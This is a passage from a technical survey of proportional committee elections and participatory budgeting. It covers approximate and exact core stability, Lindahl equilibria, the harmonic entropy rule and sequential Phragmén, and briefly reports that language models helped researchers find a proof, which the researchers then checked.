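The factor from this formula grows like the logarithm of k, so large committees again need stages, with later seats going to the voters whom the earlier draws missed. The staged version of the new proof gives 4.91 for every committee size, the best known constant. According to Song and colleagues, an earlier method by Nguyen and Song reached 5.03 in 2024. The staged bound matters only above about 55 seats, since the formula gives a lower factor for smaller committees. For large committees, the best possible factor is between 2 and 4.91.

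### Prices for voters who can only rank

For voters who compare whole committees, Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, lowered the best known factor from 32 to 6.24. In an ordinary Lindahl equilibrium, voters have equal budgets and face personal prices at which they all choose the same outcome. Its existence depends on demand changing smoothly with prices, but a voter who can only rank committees will switch abruptly from one to another.

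Song and Nguyen solve this by giving each voter a random income. Suppose a voter prefers a to b to c, the prices are 1/2 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, and the voter's income is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The voter buys a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/3. A small change in a price now changes these probabilities only slightly, so Kakutani's theorem again guarantees an equilibrium.

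A central producer supplies fractions of committees to maximise revenue, and a parameter alpha sets how much it supplies for each unit a voter buys. Suppose all incomes are close to 1. If a rival committee earned more per seat than the committees on offer, the producer would supply it instead. The prices that all n voters face for a rival of size K' therefore add up to at most about alpha × n × K'/K. Any voter who prefers the rival to everything they can afford faces a price of about 1 or more for it, so at most about a fraction alpha × K'/K of the voters can have this preference.

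For each voter, the supply also contains committees they like at least as much as their favourite affordable one, in fractions that add up to at least alpha. When the rule rounds the fractions to a single committee, it selects none of these with probability at most e^(−alpha). Rounding can exceed the seat limit by one committee, and allowing for this raises the factor to alpha + 1.

With alpha = 1, some committee is therefore stable up to a factor of 2 among 63% of the voters, and with alpha = 3, up to a factor of 4 among 95%. A council could also draw the committee by lot so that each voter has at least a 63% chance of being protected.

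Song and Nguyen fill the seats in stages to protect every voter. With alpha = 2.88, the factor is 3.88 and the first stage leaves out 5.6% of the voters. This stage uses 76% of the seats, which raises the factor to 5.08. Each later stage has 4.22 times fewer seats than the one before and adds about 24% as many objectors, which brings the total factor to 6.67. A finer analysis of large rival committees lowers it to 6.24.

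Computing such an equilibrium is hard in general, but if incomes are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that a voter can afford a price p is 1 − p. The proof's conditions are then linear and can be solved with a linear program. If there are not too many rivals to check, this gives a factor of 11.6 in polynomial time, compared with 32 for the earlier method. Ranked ballots meet this condition even if candidates have different costs, because the only rivals to check are single candidates.

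Jiang and colleagues conjecture that a factor of 2 is always achievable for monotone preferences, which would match the lower bound from the cyclic elections. For approval ballots, where such cycles do not arise, Becker and colleagues showed that a factor of 1 is always achievable.

### More objectors or larger gains

When voters have utilities, a council can choose between a coalition-size factor and a utility factor. The two coincide when the council is dividing money among clubs. Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, show that they differ for fractional committees, in which a candidate can hold part of a seat but no more than one full seat.

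In that setting, a coalition-size factor of 2 still implies a utility factor of 2. Suppose a coalition could more than double every member's utility with the seats it deserves. If it halved every fraction in its proposal, it would need half the seats and its members would still be better off than they are now. So the coalition could object even if it had to be twice as large as usual, which a coalition-size factor of 2 rules out. The same argument works for any factor.

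The reverse does not hold, because a small utility factor can come with a large coalition-size factor. Suppose there are ten seats, all voters approve one popular candidate, and nobody approves any of the others. The popular candidate gets half a seat, and the others share the remaining nine and a half. Every voter has a utility of 1/2 and could never have more than 1, so the utility factor is at most 2. But all the voters would be better off with a committee that gave the popular candidate slightly more than half a seat and nobody else anything. That committee uses about a twentieth of the seats the voters deserve, so the coalition-size factor is 20. With 100 seats it would be 200, while the utility factor would still be 2. The argument can't be reversed because doubling the fractions in this proposal would give the popular candidate more than one seat.

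PAV shows the same contrast with whole seats. Its utility factor is 2, but Jiang and colleagues note that its coalition-size factor grows at least as fast as the square root of k. Conversely, a committee with a coalition-size factor of 4.91 can shut out even a group that deserves four seats, which PAV's utility factor does not allow.

If rankings come from distances, a council can require a larger gain for an objection to count instead of a larger coalition, even though nobody reports utilities. Song and Nguyen cite an algorithm by Chen and colleagues (2019) for placing k centres among n points. Under its placement, if a group of at least n/k residents proposes a new site, at least one member already has a library within 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times their distance to that site. This guarantee protects every neighbourhood large enough to deserve a library, which a coalition-size factor above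 1 does not.

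## Approval ballots: from a factor of 16 to exactly stable committees

With ranked ballots, cyclic elections rule out any coalition-size factor below 2, but no one found an approval election that rules out a factor of 1. As Peters recounts, Cheng and colleagues proved by case analysis that every approval election with three seats has a committee in the core, and conjectured that the same holds for any number of seats. Until a proof came in September 2026, researchers worked on lowering the factor.

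The staged method of Jiang and colleagues gives a factor of 16 for approval ballots, because exactly stable lotteries exist for them too. The factor fell to 4.97 in February 2025 and to 3.65 in August. Both improvements replace the lottery with the Lindahl equilibrium, an older idea from the economics of public goods.

### One committee, many prices

A Lindahl equilibrium gives each voter personal prices at which everyone would choose to buy the same committee. The prices are personal because people who face the same price, as in an ordinary market, buy different quantities, whereas all voters get the same committee. Song and Nguyen adapted the idea to voters who can only rank committees. With approval ballots, the classical version works as long as candidates may hold fractions of a seat.

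Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025), in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, give each of the n voters a budget worth k/n of a seat. An equilibrium consists of a fractional committee and a price for each voter-candidate pair. Each candidate's prices, summed over all voters, total at most 1, the cost of a full seat, and exactly 1 if the candidate holds any part of a seat. Every voter can just afford the fractional committee, and nothing they can afford gives them a higher utility.

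One of their elections has five voters and three seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve a, b and c, and voters 4 and 5 approve d and e. Electing a, b and c is not stable, because voters 4 and 5 deserve 1.2 seats and could elect d. In an equilibrium, each voter has a budget of 3/5 of a seat and each candidate holds 3/5 of a seat. Voters 1 to 3 face a price of 1/3 for each candidate they approve, so each pays 3 × 3/5 × 1/3 = 3/5. Voters 4 and 5 face a price of 1/2 for d and for e, so each also pays 3/5. No voter could do better by shifting money between approved candidates, because they all have the same price for that voter. The utilities are 1.8 for the first three voters and 1.2 for the other two.

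No coalition can object to such an equilibrium, even by proposing another fractional committee. Voters who prefer the proposal can't afford it at their own prices, since otherwise they would have chosen it. If s voters prefer it, it therefore costs them more than s × k/n in total. But each candidate's prices add up to at most 1, so a proposal's total cost is at most its size. The proposal must then have more than s × k/n seats, which is more than the coalition deserves.

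### Rounding the fractions

The fractions must be rounded to whole seats to give an actual committee. The rounded committee is stable if it gives each voter at least the whole-number part of their equilibrium utility. A voter who prefers another committee to the rounded one gets at least one more approved candidate from it, and so also prefers it to the equilibrium. Too few voters prefer any given committee to the equilibrium to form a valid objection. In the five-voter election, every voter needs at least one approved winner, so a, b and d form a stable committee.

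In May 2026 Becker and colleagues proved that such a rounding exists for every fractional committee with up to five voters. With more voters it may not exist, but for six or seven they adapted the equilibrium so that a rounding still produced a core committee. Their argument allows voters to have different weights, so it covers electorates of any size with at most seven different ballots. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) extended the result to eight voters. Other exact results limit the number of seats or candidates. In 2025 Peters covered elections with up to eight seats and, separately, those with up to 15 candidates. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) added the nine-seat case.

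For larger elections, Gao and colleagues draw the committee at random, with chances based on the equilibrium shares. They use a strongly Rayleigh distribution that always fills the same number of seats. Under this distribution, the number of winners a voter approves behaves like the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses, which makes the chance of a bad result easy to bound.

If each candidate's chance of winning equaled its share, a voter with an equilibrium utility of 1 could have no approved winner more than a third of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply all shares by about 2.15, capping each at one full seat. This voter then has no approved winner at most 12% of the time. A voter with an equilibrium utility of 2 or more gets fewer approved winners than that utility rounded down at most 7% of the time, and falls short by two or more winners at most 1.3% of the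 time.

To have enough seats for this, they compute the equilibrium for a committee with only 36% of the seats. This alone worsens the approximation by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Later stages use the remaining seats for the voters who fell short, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues. With the best choice of numbers, the overall factor is about 4.9. Nguyen and Song had independently reached 4.97 with their ordinal version of the equilibrium.

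Gao and colleagues improve on this by separately treating voters who are exactly one winner short. As long as some candidate has many supporters among these voters, they add that candidate to the committee, which makes up the shortfall for all of those supporters. If they run out of such candidates early, the voters who are still one winner short can't add much to any objection, because everyone who gains from a proposal must approve one of its new candidates, and no new candidate has many supporters among these voters. Either way, the later stages have to serve at most 2.7% of the voters, with about 12% of the seats.

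The result is a factor of 3.61 for very large committees and 3.65 for all sizes. For up to 28 seats, it is enough to take an exactly stable committee of eight and fill the other seats arbitrarily, which gives a factor of at most 28/8 = 3.5. The method also runs in randomised polynomial time, whereas the best factor Nguyen and Song could compute that fast was 9.94.

Random rounding seems unlikely to bring the factor down to 1, because being one winner short can be enough for a voter to join an objection, and a random draw always leaves some voters short.

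### Four conditions on payments

In September 2026 Becker and colleagues replaced the fractional committee with payments for a committee of whole seats. Each voter has one euro, pays some of it to winners they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve. The quota is n/k euros. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions:

- Budget condition: each voter's payments and reserve add up to one euro.
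- Reserve condition: no voter pays a winner more than the voter keeps in reserve.
- Loser condition: the supporters of each losing candidate together hold less than a quota in reserve.
- Winner condition: no winner receives more than a quota.

Suppose a coalition proposes a set of candidates, and every member approves more candidates in it than in the committee. We charge each member what they already paid for each approved winner that the proposal keeps, and their full reserve for each approved newcomer. For example, say a voter paid 20 cents for one winner and 30 cents for another, and has 50 cents in reserve. If the proposal keeps the first winner and replaces the second with two newcomers the voter approves, we charge the voter 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 cents.

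The bill is always at least one euro. For each winner the voter loses, a newcomer takes that winner's place and, by the reserve condition, costs at least as much. There is also at least one more newcomer, who costs the full reserve. So the bill is at least the old payments plus the reserve, which add up to one euro by the budget condition.

A coalition of s voters is therefore charged at least s euros. But each winner in the proposal receives at most a quota, and each newcomer receives less than a quota. Since the proposal has at least one newcomer, the total is less than one quota per candidate. So the coalition has fewer voters than the proposal requires.

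The four conditions are slightly stronger than the core. They hold for some payments exactly when the committee meets a property that Becker and colleagues call core+, which also rules out objections by fractions of voters who propose fractions of candidates. A linear program can find these payments or show that none exist, while checking the ordinary core is computationally hard. Gölz and Yaghoubizade had proposed an equivalent condition in August 2026 as a plausible target for a voting rule, because they could not find an election in which no committee meets it.

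### Why equal payments fall short

Becker and colleagues show that PAV fits this framework, even though it isn't defined in terms of money. Suppose each voter with r approved winners splits their euro into r + 1 equal parts, one for each of those winners and one for the reserve. The budget and reserve conditions hold. The loser condition holds too, because a voter's reserve, 1/(r + 1), equals what one more approved winner would add to the PAV score. If a losing candidate's supporters held a quota in reserve, electing that candidate would raise the score by at least a quota, and the earlier swap argument would then give a committee with a higher score than PAV's.

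The winner condition can fail. In Peters's election with four voters and eight seats, PAV can elect a and b, which voters 1 and 2 both approve, and all six candidates of voters 3 and 4. A quota is half a euro, but voters 1 and 2 each pay a third of a euro to a and a third to b, so a and b receive two thirds each. Other payments don't help, because if a and b receive at most half a euro each, voters 1 and 2 keep at least one euro between them. One of them then has at least half a euro left, which is enough to pay for c, which only voter 1 approves, or d, which only voter 2 approves.

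If c replaces one of the six candidates, the conditions can all hold. Voter 1 pays 20 cents each to a and b and 30 cents to c, and keeps 30 cents. Voter 2 pays 30 cents each to a and b and keeps 40 cents. Voters 3 and 4 split their euros equally. Candidates a and b receive exactly half a euro each, and no losing candidate's supporters have that much left between them.

The proof that the conditions imply the core uses the winner condition only for winners whom the coalition wants to keep. So a coalition can successfully object to a PAV committee only if it wants to keep some of the current winners, as voters 1 and 2 do. By contrast, the payments in the Method of Equal Shares meet the budget, loser and winner conditions, but voters may spend everything and have no reserve.

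### The harmonic entropy rule

Voters therefore sometimes have to split their euros unevenly, so a rule needs a way to score uneven splits. The swap argument works for PAV because a voter's score rises by exactly the reserve when the voter gets another winner, and Becker and colleagues wanted to keep this feature.

They start with what they call the Robin Hood operator. When a voter gets a new winner, the voter moves money to it from the largest amounts, including the reserve, until these amounts and the new winner's are equal. Amounts already below that common level stay as they are. For voter 2, who has 40 cents in reserve and pays 30 cents each to a and b, a third winner would bring all four amounts to 25 cents. If we keep adding winners, the split eventually becomes equal.

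The score of an equal split is the voter's contribution to the PAV score, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r. For any other split, we add winners until the split is equal, then subtract the reserves the voter had before each step. Voter 2 reaches an equal split after one step, with three winners and a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, about 1.83, and subtracting the reserve of 0.40 gives 1.43. An equal split between two winners and the reserve would have scored 1.50. An uneven split always scores less than an equal one with the same number of winners.

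Becker and colleagues call this score harmonic entropy, because sums like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 are harmonic numbers. They show that it is a discrete version of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread.

For each committee, the harmonic entropy rule finds the payments with the highest total score, subject to the budget, reserve and winner conditions. It then elects the committee with the highest total. In the four-voter election, both committees have a PAV score of 7.9. Under the new rule, the one without c scores 7.57, because voters 1 and 2 can pay a and b at most 25 cents each on average and must keep large reserves. The one with c scores at least 7.78, so the new rule ranks it higher.

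PAV maximises the same score but uses the loser condition instead of the winner condition. Peters and Skowron had shown that no rule based only on the voters' utilities can always find a core committee. The new rule avoids this obstacle because its payments also depend on which voters share a winner, since these voters share the cost.

### The swap argument

The rule doesn't impose the loser condition, so the proof has to show that the winning committee meets it anyway. Suppose the committee doesn't meet it. Then the supporters of some losing candidate hold R euros in reserve, where R is at least a quota.

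If each of these supporters applies the Robin Hood operator to pay for the candidate, each supporter's score rises by their reserve, for a total increase of R. Payments to the other winners don't increase, so those winners still meet the winner condition. The candidate may receive more than a quota. If so, each supporter mixes the old and new payments, with a weight of quota/R on the new ones, which brings the candidate down to a quota or less. Because the score is concave, a mixture scores at least the weighted average of its parts, so the total still rises by at least quota/R × R, which is one quota.

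The committee now has k + 1 members, so one must be removed. Before the removal, voters spend their reserves on approved winners who have received less than a quota, until nobody with money left approves such a winner. Payments total at most n euros, so the winner who receives the least gets at most n/(k + 1) euros. This is less than a quota, so all of that winner's supporters must have spent their whole reserves.

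We remove this winner, and each supporter keeps the refund as a new reserve. If several sets of payments tie for the highest score, Becker and colleagues start from the one with the smallest total reserve. They prove that the refund then exactly reverses a Robin Hood step, so each supporter's score falls by their refund and the total score falls by at most n/(k + 1).

With 100 voters and ten seats, adding the candidate raises the score by at least 10, and removing the member who contributes least lowers it by at most 100/11, or about 9.1. The swap therefore raises the score, which contradicts the rule's choice of committee. So the winning committee meets all four conditions, and the core is never empty. The ABCVotingLean project has verified this theorem in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

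The proof works for any quota larger than n/(k + 1), so some committee is stable even if a coalition needs only slightly more than n/(k + 1) voters for each candidate it proposes. With 100 voters and ten seats, a stable committee would still exist if 46 voters, rather than the usual 50, could propose five candidates. The quota cannot be any lower, because if k + 1 equally large groups each want a different candidate, one group of n/(k + 1) voters gets nothing.

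### Computing and explaining the result

Finding the committee with the highest harmonic entropy is NP-hard, as is finding the one with the highest PAV score. But the proof that such a committee is in the core only requires comparing it with committees that differ by one swap. A search by single swaps, like the one for PAV, therefore also ends with a committee in the core. With ten seats, it needs at most 644 swaps, however many people vote.

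This takes polynomial time, but it may be slow in practice because the search solves a linear program for every swap it tests. With 100 voters and ten seats, these programs can have about 2.6 million variables in the form Becker and colleagues describe.

The harmonic entropy rule is Pareto efficient, but charging the same price for every winner can't always justify its result. Suppose thirteen voters with one euro each fill two seats. Five approve a and b, five approve a and c, and three approve only d. The rule elects a and d. The three supporters of d have three euros, so the price can be at most 3. The other ten voters have at least seven euros left after paying for a, so either the supporters of b or the supporters of c have at least 3.50 left, which is more than the price of a seat.

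*Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (November 2026) adds a penalty to PAV to make it affordable. It starts from a penalised version of the harmonic entropy rule, which gives affordable outcomes that still satisfy core+.

### How the proof came about

Becker and colleagues say they were first looking for an approximate result. They worked with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which started by rounding a Lindahl equilibrium and reached a factor of about 2.065. They kept asking it to improve the bound, try other objective functions and make more use of the conditions that define the equilibrium. During this long session, the model found the harmonic entropy rule and the proof that it works. The researchers suggested, among other things, aiming for core+ instead of the core.

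Two other models helped with the presentation. Claude Opus 5.5 suggested defining the score step by step, as above, and Gemini 4 Argon helped the researchers understand the removal step. The researchers checked the results themselves, rewrote the proofs and looked for simplifications and extensions.

The penalised version of the harmonic entropy rule has a similar history. ChatGPT Sol 6.1 proposed it, with an argument that it works, while its user was investigating something else. Twelve days later, Aziz and Vollen published a related result that they had found independently.

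### A simple rule with a factor of 2

The best factor that a committee can reach is now known to be 1, but this doesn't improve the factor of any older rule. PAV's coalition-size factor still grows at least as fast as the square root of k. According to Becker and colleagues, Lin and Wang proved in *Sequential Phragmén Guarantees 2-Approximate Core Stability* (September 2026) that another old rule, sequential Phragmén, has a coalition-size factor of at most 2.

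Under this rule, voters earn money at a constant rate instead of receiving it all at the start. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold the price of a seat, they buy the candidate and their balances drop to zero. This continues until all the seats are full.

In Phragmén's example, 4,000 voters fill five seats, so a seat costs 800 euros. All of them approve a, 3,000 also approve party B's candidates and 1,000 also approve party C's. When each voter has earned 20 cents, they buy a. B's supporters then need about 27 cents each for a seat, so they buy one when each voter has earned about 47 cents and another at about 73 cents. At one euro, they can afford a third, and C's supporters have saved the 80 cents each they need for one. The committee has a, three candidates from B and one from C, the same as under Equal Shares.

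The factor of 2 is tight, because voters can make their purchases at unlucky times. Suppose a coalition deserves 100 seats, all its members approve the same large set of candidates, and each voter earns about one euro over the election. The members buy a shared candidate as soon as they hold one cent each on average. Now suppose they also approve other candidates, which they take turns buying with outsiders. Each member buys one whenever their savings reach slightly less than 2 cents.

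At any moment, the members' balances are then spread evenly between zero and just under 2 cents, so the average stays below one cent and they never buy a shared candidate. Each member gets about 50 winners. A proposal with slightly more than 50 of the shared candidates would be better for all of them. The coalition is almost twice the size needed to make this proposal, and that ratio approaches 2 as the coalition and the electorate grow.

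| Method | Coalition-size factor | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable lottery, filled in stages | at most 16 | existence proof only |
| Equilibrium of Nguyen and Song | at most 4.97 | 9.94 in polynomial time |
| Rounding by Gao and colleagues | at most 3.65 | randomised polynomial time |
| PAV | grows at least like √k | NP-hard |
| Sequential Phragmén | 2 | simple arithmetic |
| Harmonic entropy with local search | 1 | polynomial time, but large linear programs |

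Sequential Phragmén protects small groups better than its factor of 2 suggests. That factor alone would allow a rule to ignore a group of up to two quotas, but the payments under this rule also meet the budget and loser conditions. If a full quota of voters all approved the same losing candidate and none of the winners, each would still have their whole euro, which the loser condition forbids. So at least one voter in such a group always approves a winner. The rule seems a reasonable substitute for an exactly stable committee when an election office has to count by hand or explain every seat, though an office that can run a large optimisation no longer has to accept any shortfall.

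## Participatory budgeting: projects with different costs

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how their city should spend part of its budget. Most projects must be funded in full or not at all, and their costs vary widely. Peters and colleagues report that in 2019 the 16th arrondissement of Paris funded a €560,000 refurbishment of a sports facility and €3,000 of materials for a school board game. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 42% of Polish cities with over 5,000 inhabitants held such votes in 2021, and that these cities spent 627.5 million złoty in total.

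With n voters and a budget b, a coalition of s voters may propose any set of projects that costs at most s × b/n. A list of winning projects is in the core if no coalition can propose a set that every member prefers. Whether a list is in the core depends on how one measures utility. If voters score the projects, a voter's utility is the sum of their scores for the winners. If voters only approve projects, utility can be either the number of approved winners or their total cost. For a voter who approves both Paris projects, the two are worth the same if utility is the number of approved winners, but the sports facility is worth 187 times as much if utility is total cost.

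### A budget without a stable list

When Rey and Maly (2023) surveyed the field in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, nobody knew whether approval ballots always allow a list in the core. Later that year, Maly (2023) showed in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* that they do not under the cost measure, which he describes as standard in practice. His counterexample has three voters and a budget of 15, so each voter's share is 5. Each pair of voters shares a project that costs 8, and each voter also has two private projects, which cost 5 and 2.

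- If no shared project wins, each voter has a utility of at most 7. Any two voters own 10 and can object with their shared project, which is worth 8 to both.
- Two shared projects cost 16, so only one can win. Suppose it belongs to voters 1 and 2. Voter 3 must then get the private project that costs 5, because otherwise voter 3 has at most 2 and can buy it alone.
- This leaves 2, enough for one small project, so voter 1 or voter 2 goes without theirs. Suppose it is voter 1, who then has 8, while voter 3 has at most 7. Together they own 10, which pays for their shared project and voter 1's small one. Voter 1 would have 10 and voter 3 would have 8.

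Some lists come close. If the city funds the project of voters 1 and 2 and both of voter 3's private projects, the best objection raises voter 3's utility only from 7 to 8. The utility factor is therefore 8/7, and no list has a lower one. If the costs are adjusted, the construction works for nearly any measure under which more expensive projects are worth more, including the square root and logarithm of the cost.

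The proof that exactly stable committees exist fails here because voters can gain by small amounts. In that proof, the bills reach one euro per objecting voter only because every gain is at least one whole candidate, charged at the voter's full reserve. Voter 3 gains only an eighth of what a shared project is worth, so a proportionate charge is an eighth of the reserve, and the bill can be less than a euro.

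Scores cause the same problem even if all projects cost the same, as Peters and colleagues show with six voters. Suppose the budget covers three of six projects, so any two voters can pay for one. Voter 1 gives projects a, b and c scores of 100, 10 and 1, voter 2 gives these scores to b, c and a, and voter 3 gives them to c, a and b. Voters 4 to 6 score d, e and f in the same way, and all other scores are zero. One of the two trios gets at most one winner. If voters 1 to 3 get only a, voters 2 and 3 can object with c, which gives both of them ten times as much utility. Scores that are further apart make this gain arbitrarily large, so no purely multiplicative utility factor can work. The usual remedy is to add one extra project to the winners before comparing, and here adding c would end the objection.

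### Rules that ignore prices

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) has a utility factor of 2 for committees but loses this guarantee when costs differ. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional town of 90,000 residents and a budget of $90,000. The 60,000 residents of Leftside approve three projects that cost $20,000 each. The other 30,000 residents approve one project, which costs more than their $30,000 share but fits within the budget alongside two of Leftside's projects.

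Funding all three Leftside projects gives a PAV score of 60,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110,000. Funding two of them and the other project gives 120,000, so PAV ranks this list higher. But the Leftside residents' share of the budget is $60,000, which is enough for all three of their projects. If every project cost $30,000, the same lists would fit the budget, but Leftside's fair number of projects would be two. A rule that depends only on utilities and on which lists fit the budget must give the same result in both cases, so it is unfair in one of them.

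Sequential Phragmén takes prices into account, but it can leave most of the budget unspent. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of $200. All of them approve a project that costs $200, and one of them also approves a project that costs $1. Once each voter has received $1, that one voter buys the cheap project. When the whole budget has been handed out, the voters have only $199 left, so they can't buy the $200 project.

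### A mix of additive and multiplicative slack

Fain and colleagues combined multiplicative and additive slack in 2018. In their main version of the core, a coalition may propose how to spend the whole budget, but each member's utility from the proposal is multiplied by the coalition's share of the voters. If half the voters object, for example, their utilities from the proposal are halved. The objection is valid only if every member's scaled utility is at least (1 + δ) times their current utility plus a fixed amount, and at least one member's is higher than that. The fixed amount is measured in units of the utility a voter gets from their favourite project.

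For committees, δ can be zero and the fixed amount can be 2. With a budget constraint, δ has to be positive, and the fixed amount grows roughly like the logarithm of the smallest of three numbers: the number of voters, the highest utility a voter can have, and the total cost of the proposed projects divided by the budget. So if the proposed projects together cost only a few times the budget, the fixed amount is close to a constant.

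That constant may be large, though. The bound also contains a factor of 1/δ⁴, which is 16 if δ is 1/2 and 10,000 if δ is 1/10, and another constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The result shows how the shortfall grows, but a city with 30 winning projects can't use it to determine whether its list is acceptable.

### Equal Shares with scores

The Method of Equal Shares extends to scores if the supporters of a project pay in proportion to their scores, unless they run out of money. In each round, the project with the lowest price per point wins. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) gives an example with three voters and a budget of 6, so each voter starts with 2.

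| Project | Cost | Score of voter 1 | Score of voter 2 | Score of voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Project b has four points in total and costs 1/2 per point, the lowest price, so voters 2 and 3 pay 1 each. Project a is next at 2/3 per point, so voter 1 pays 4/3 and voter 2 pays 2/3. The supporters of c then have only 5/3 between them, less than its cost of 2, so the rule stops with 2 unspent. A city would normally use this leftover money to fund c.

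Peters and colleagues prove that the rule has a utility factor of at most 4 × log(2 × u_max/u_min), if voters may add one project from the proposal. Here u_max is the highest utility any voter can get from an affordable list, and u_min is the lowest utility above zero. If scores run from 1 to 10 and the city can afford up to 20 projects, u_max is 200 and u_min is 1, so the factor is 4 × log 400, or about 24. Under the cost measure, the factor is about 26 for a city with a €1 million budget whose cheapest project costs €3,000.

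A factor of 24 guarantees nothing to this city. Each voter may add their favourite project from the proposal to the outcome before comparing the two, so the outcome is worth at least that project's score to them. A proposal with 20 projects can't be worth more than 20 times that score. In general, a factor of alpha with this allowance can rule out only objections that propose more than alpha projects. With scores from 1 to 10, the Equal Shares bound can therefore rule out an objection only when the city can afford at least 25 projects. The rule may do much better than this bound.

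### Constant factors

In *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing*, Munagala, Shen and colleagues (2021) prove that some list always has a utility factor below 9.27, a bound that doesn't grow with the scores. The guarantee allows one extra project, which need not come from the proposal.

The proof starts from the personal prices of a Lindahl equilibrium that funds fractions of projects. Suppose a proposal would multiply a voter's utility by γ. Funding only 1/γ of each proposed project would give this voter at least their current utility, so it would cost them at least their share of the budget. The full proposal therefore costs them at least γ shares. Since the prices of a project add up to at most its cost, the number of voters who can gain this much is at most 1/γ of the number the proposal would normally need.

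The proof uses this slack to round the fractions. If the city draws whole projects at random, with the fractions as probabilities, each voter's expected utility stays the same, but some voters get far less than that expectation. Later stages serve these voters with smaller and smaller budgets, as in the staged method for committees. A smaller budget allows more objectors for the same proposal, and the factor of γ makes up for this. The extra project covers voters with very low utility in the equilibrium. For example, a voter whose only approved project has a probability of one fifth gets nothing four times out of five.

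Munagala and colleagues also state that a polynomial-time version achieves a factor of 15.2. If further projects add less and less utility, as a second playground might, their factor is 67.37, and no rule can guarantee 1.015. If voters can have any preferences in which more projects are never worse, no rule can guarantee any factor, even one that grows with the numbers of voters and projects.

### Exact stability up to one project

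*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, September 2026) removed the multiplicative factor. Skowron proves that there is always a list for which, under every affordable proposal, at least one coalition member gains less than the score of that member's favourite project.

Skowron's rule adapts the harmonic entropy rule so that, when voters score projects, it favours spreading each voter's money evenly per point. The swap argument fails when costs are unequal, because replacing one project with another can exceed the budget. Skowron therefore lets lists of any cost compete and subtracts a penalty proportional to each list's cost from its entropy.

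With this penalty, the winning list always fits the budget, because any list that costs too much contains a project whose removal reduces the penalties by more than it reduces the entropy. The supporters of a losing project also never have enough in reserve to pay for it, with each reserve weighted by that voter's score. If they did, adding the project would give the list at least as high a score, and the rule breaks ties in favour of the more expensive list. These two facts replace the swap, and the rest of the proof charges objecting voters as before.

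If voters count their approved projects, any gain is at least one whole project, so the theorem gives a list in the exact core, whatever the projects cost. For scores, the theorem also improves the factor from 9.27 to 2. Suppose a voter's gain is smaller than the score of their favourite project. If that project lost, adding it as the extra project raises their utility by more than the gain. If it won, their utility is already at least that score, so the gain less than doubles it.

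The table compares these guarantees for a city that can afford up to 20 projects, with scores from 1 to 10. It shows the lowest total score a proposal must offer a voter for an objection to count, if the voter's favourite project scores 10 and is in the proposal but not on the list.

| Guarantee | Voter with 0 points now | Voter with 10 points now |
|---|---|---|
| Exact core (may be empty) | 1 | 11 |
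| Skowron, core up to one | 10 | 20 |
| Munagala and colleagues, 9.27 | 93 | 186 |
| Munagala and colleagues, 15.2 in polynomial time | 153 | impossible |
| Equal Shares, 24 | impossible | impossible |

The allowance of one favourite project is still generous when projects are large. In Maly's instance, it permits a list with only the three private projects that cost 5, although any two voters could raise their utility from 5 to 8.

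Skowron gives no polynomial-time algorithm for his rule. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) gives one for a weaker guarantee, which also allows one extra project. Under this guarantee, if a proposal is worth at least some fixed amount to every member of a coalition, the list must give at least one member that amount.

### Further constraints

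Cities often add conditions, such as requiring at least one project that improves public safety or limiting the number of projects in each district. Such conditions can leave the core empty even with approval ballots and equal costs. Suppose a city can fund 100 projects, and ten equally large groups of voters each approve ten projects of their own. A condition allows at most ten of these 100 projects to win. Some group then has at most one winner, but its tenth of the budget would fund all ten of its projects, so it could object with those.

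*Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* argues that such an objection ignores the other voters. In its version of the core, those voters first keep current winners up to their own share of the seats, and the coalition may add only projects that the conditions still allow. In the example, the other nine groups can keep all ten winners, so the coalition cannot add an eleventh.

A smoothed Nash product then has a utility factor of e, about 2.72. This rule adds 1 to every voter's utility, measured in units of the favourite project, and picks the permitted list with the largest product. Suppose a quarter of the n voters could multiply their smoothed utility by e with other projects. This would raise the sum of the logarithms by at least n/4. If the city removes the right winners to make room, the other voters' losses lower the sum by at most 3/4 × log(4/3) × n, or about 0.22n.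 The sum would rise overall, so the rule would have picked the other list. By the same argument, a coalition of half the voters can't double its smoothed utility, and the factor reaches e only for very small coalitions. No rule can guarantee a factor below 16/15 under such conditions.

This result requires equal costs because the smoothed product, like PAV, does not take costs into account. For unequal costs without further conditions, the same work derives a constant utility factor from the coalition-size factor of 32.

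### Auditing a funded list

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. A resident can ask how unfair one particular list is, rather than asking for a better rule. Suppose 100 voters share a budget for ten projects of equal cost. Sixty of them vote for the same ten projects in the north and the others vote for projects in the south, so only northern projects are funded. The 40 southern voters' share of the budget would pay for four projects, but they could all benefit from a single southern project, which the shares of ten voters would cover. Their coalition is four times as large as it needs to be, so the list has a coalition-size factor of 4.

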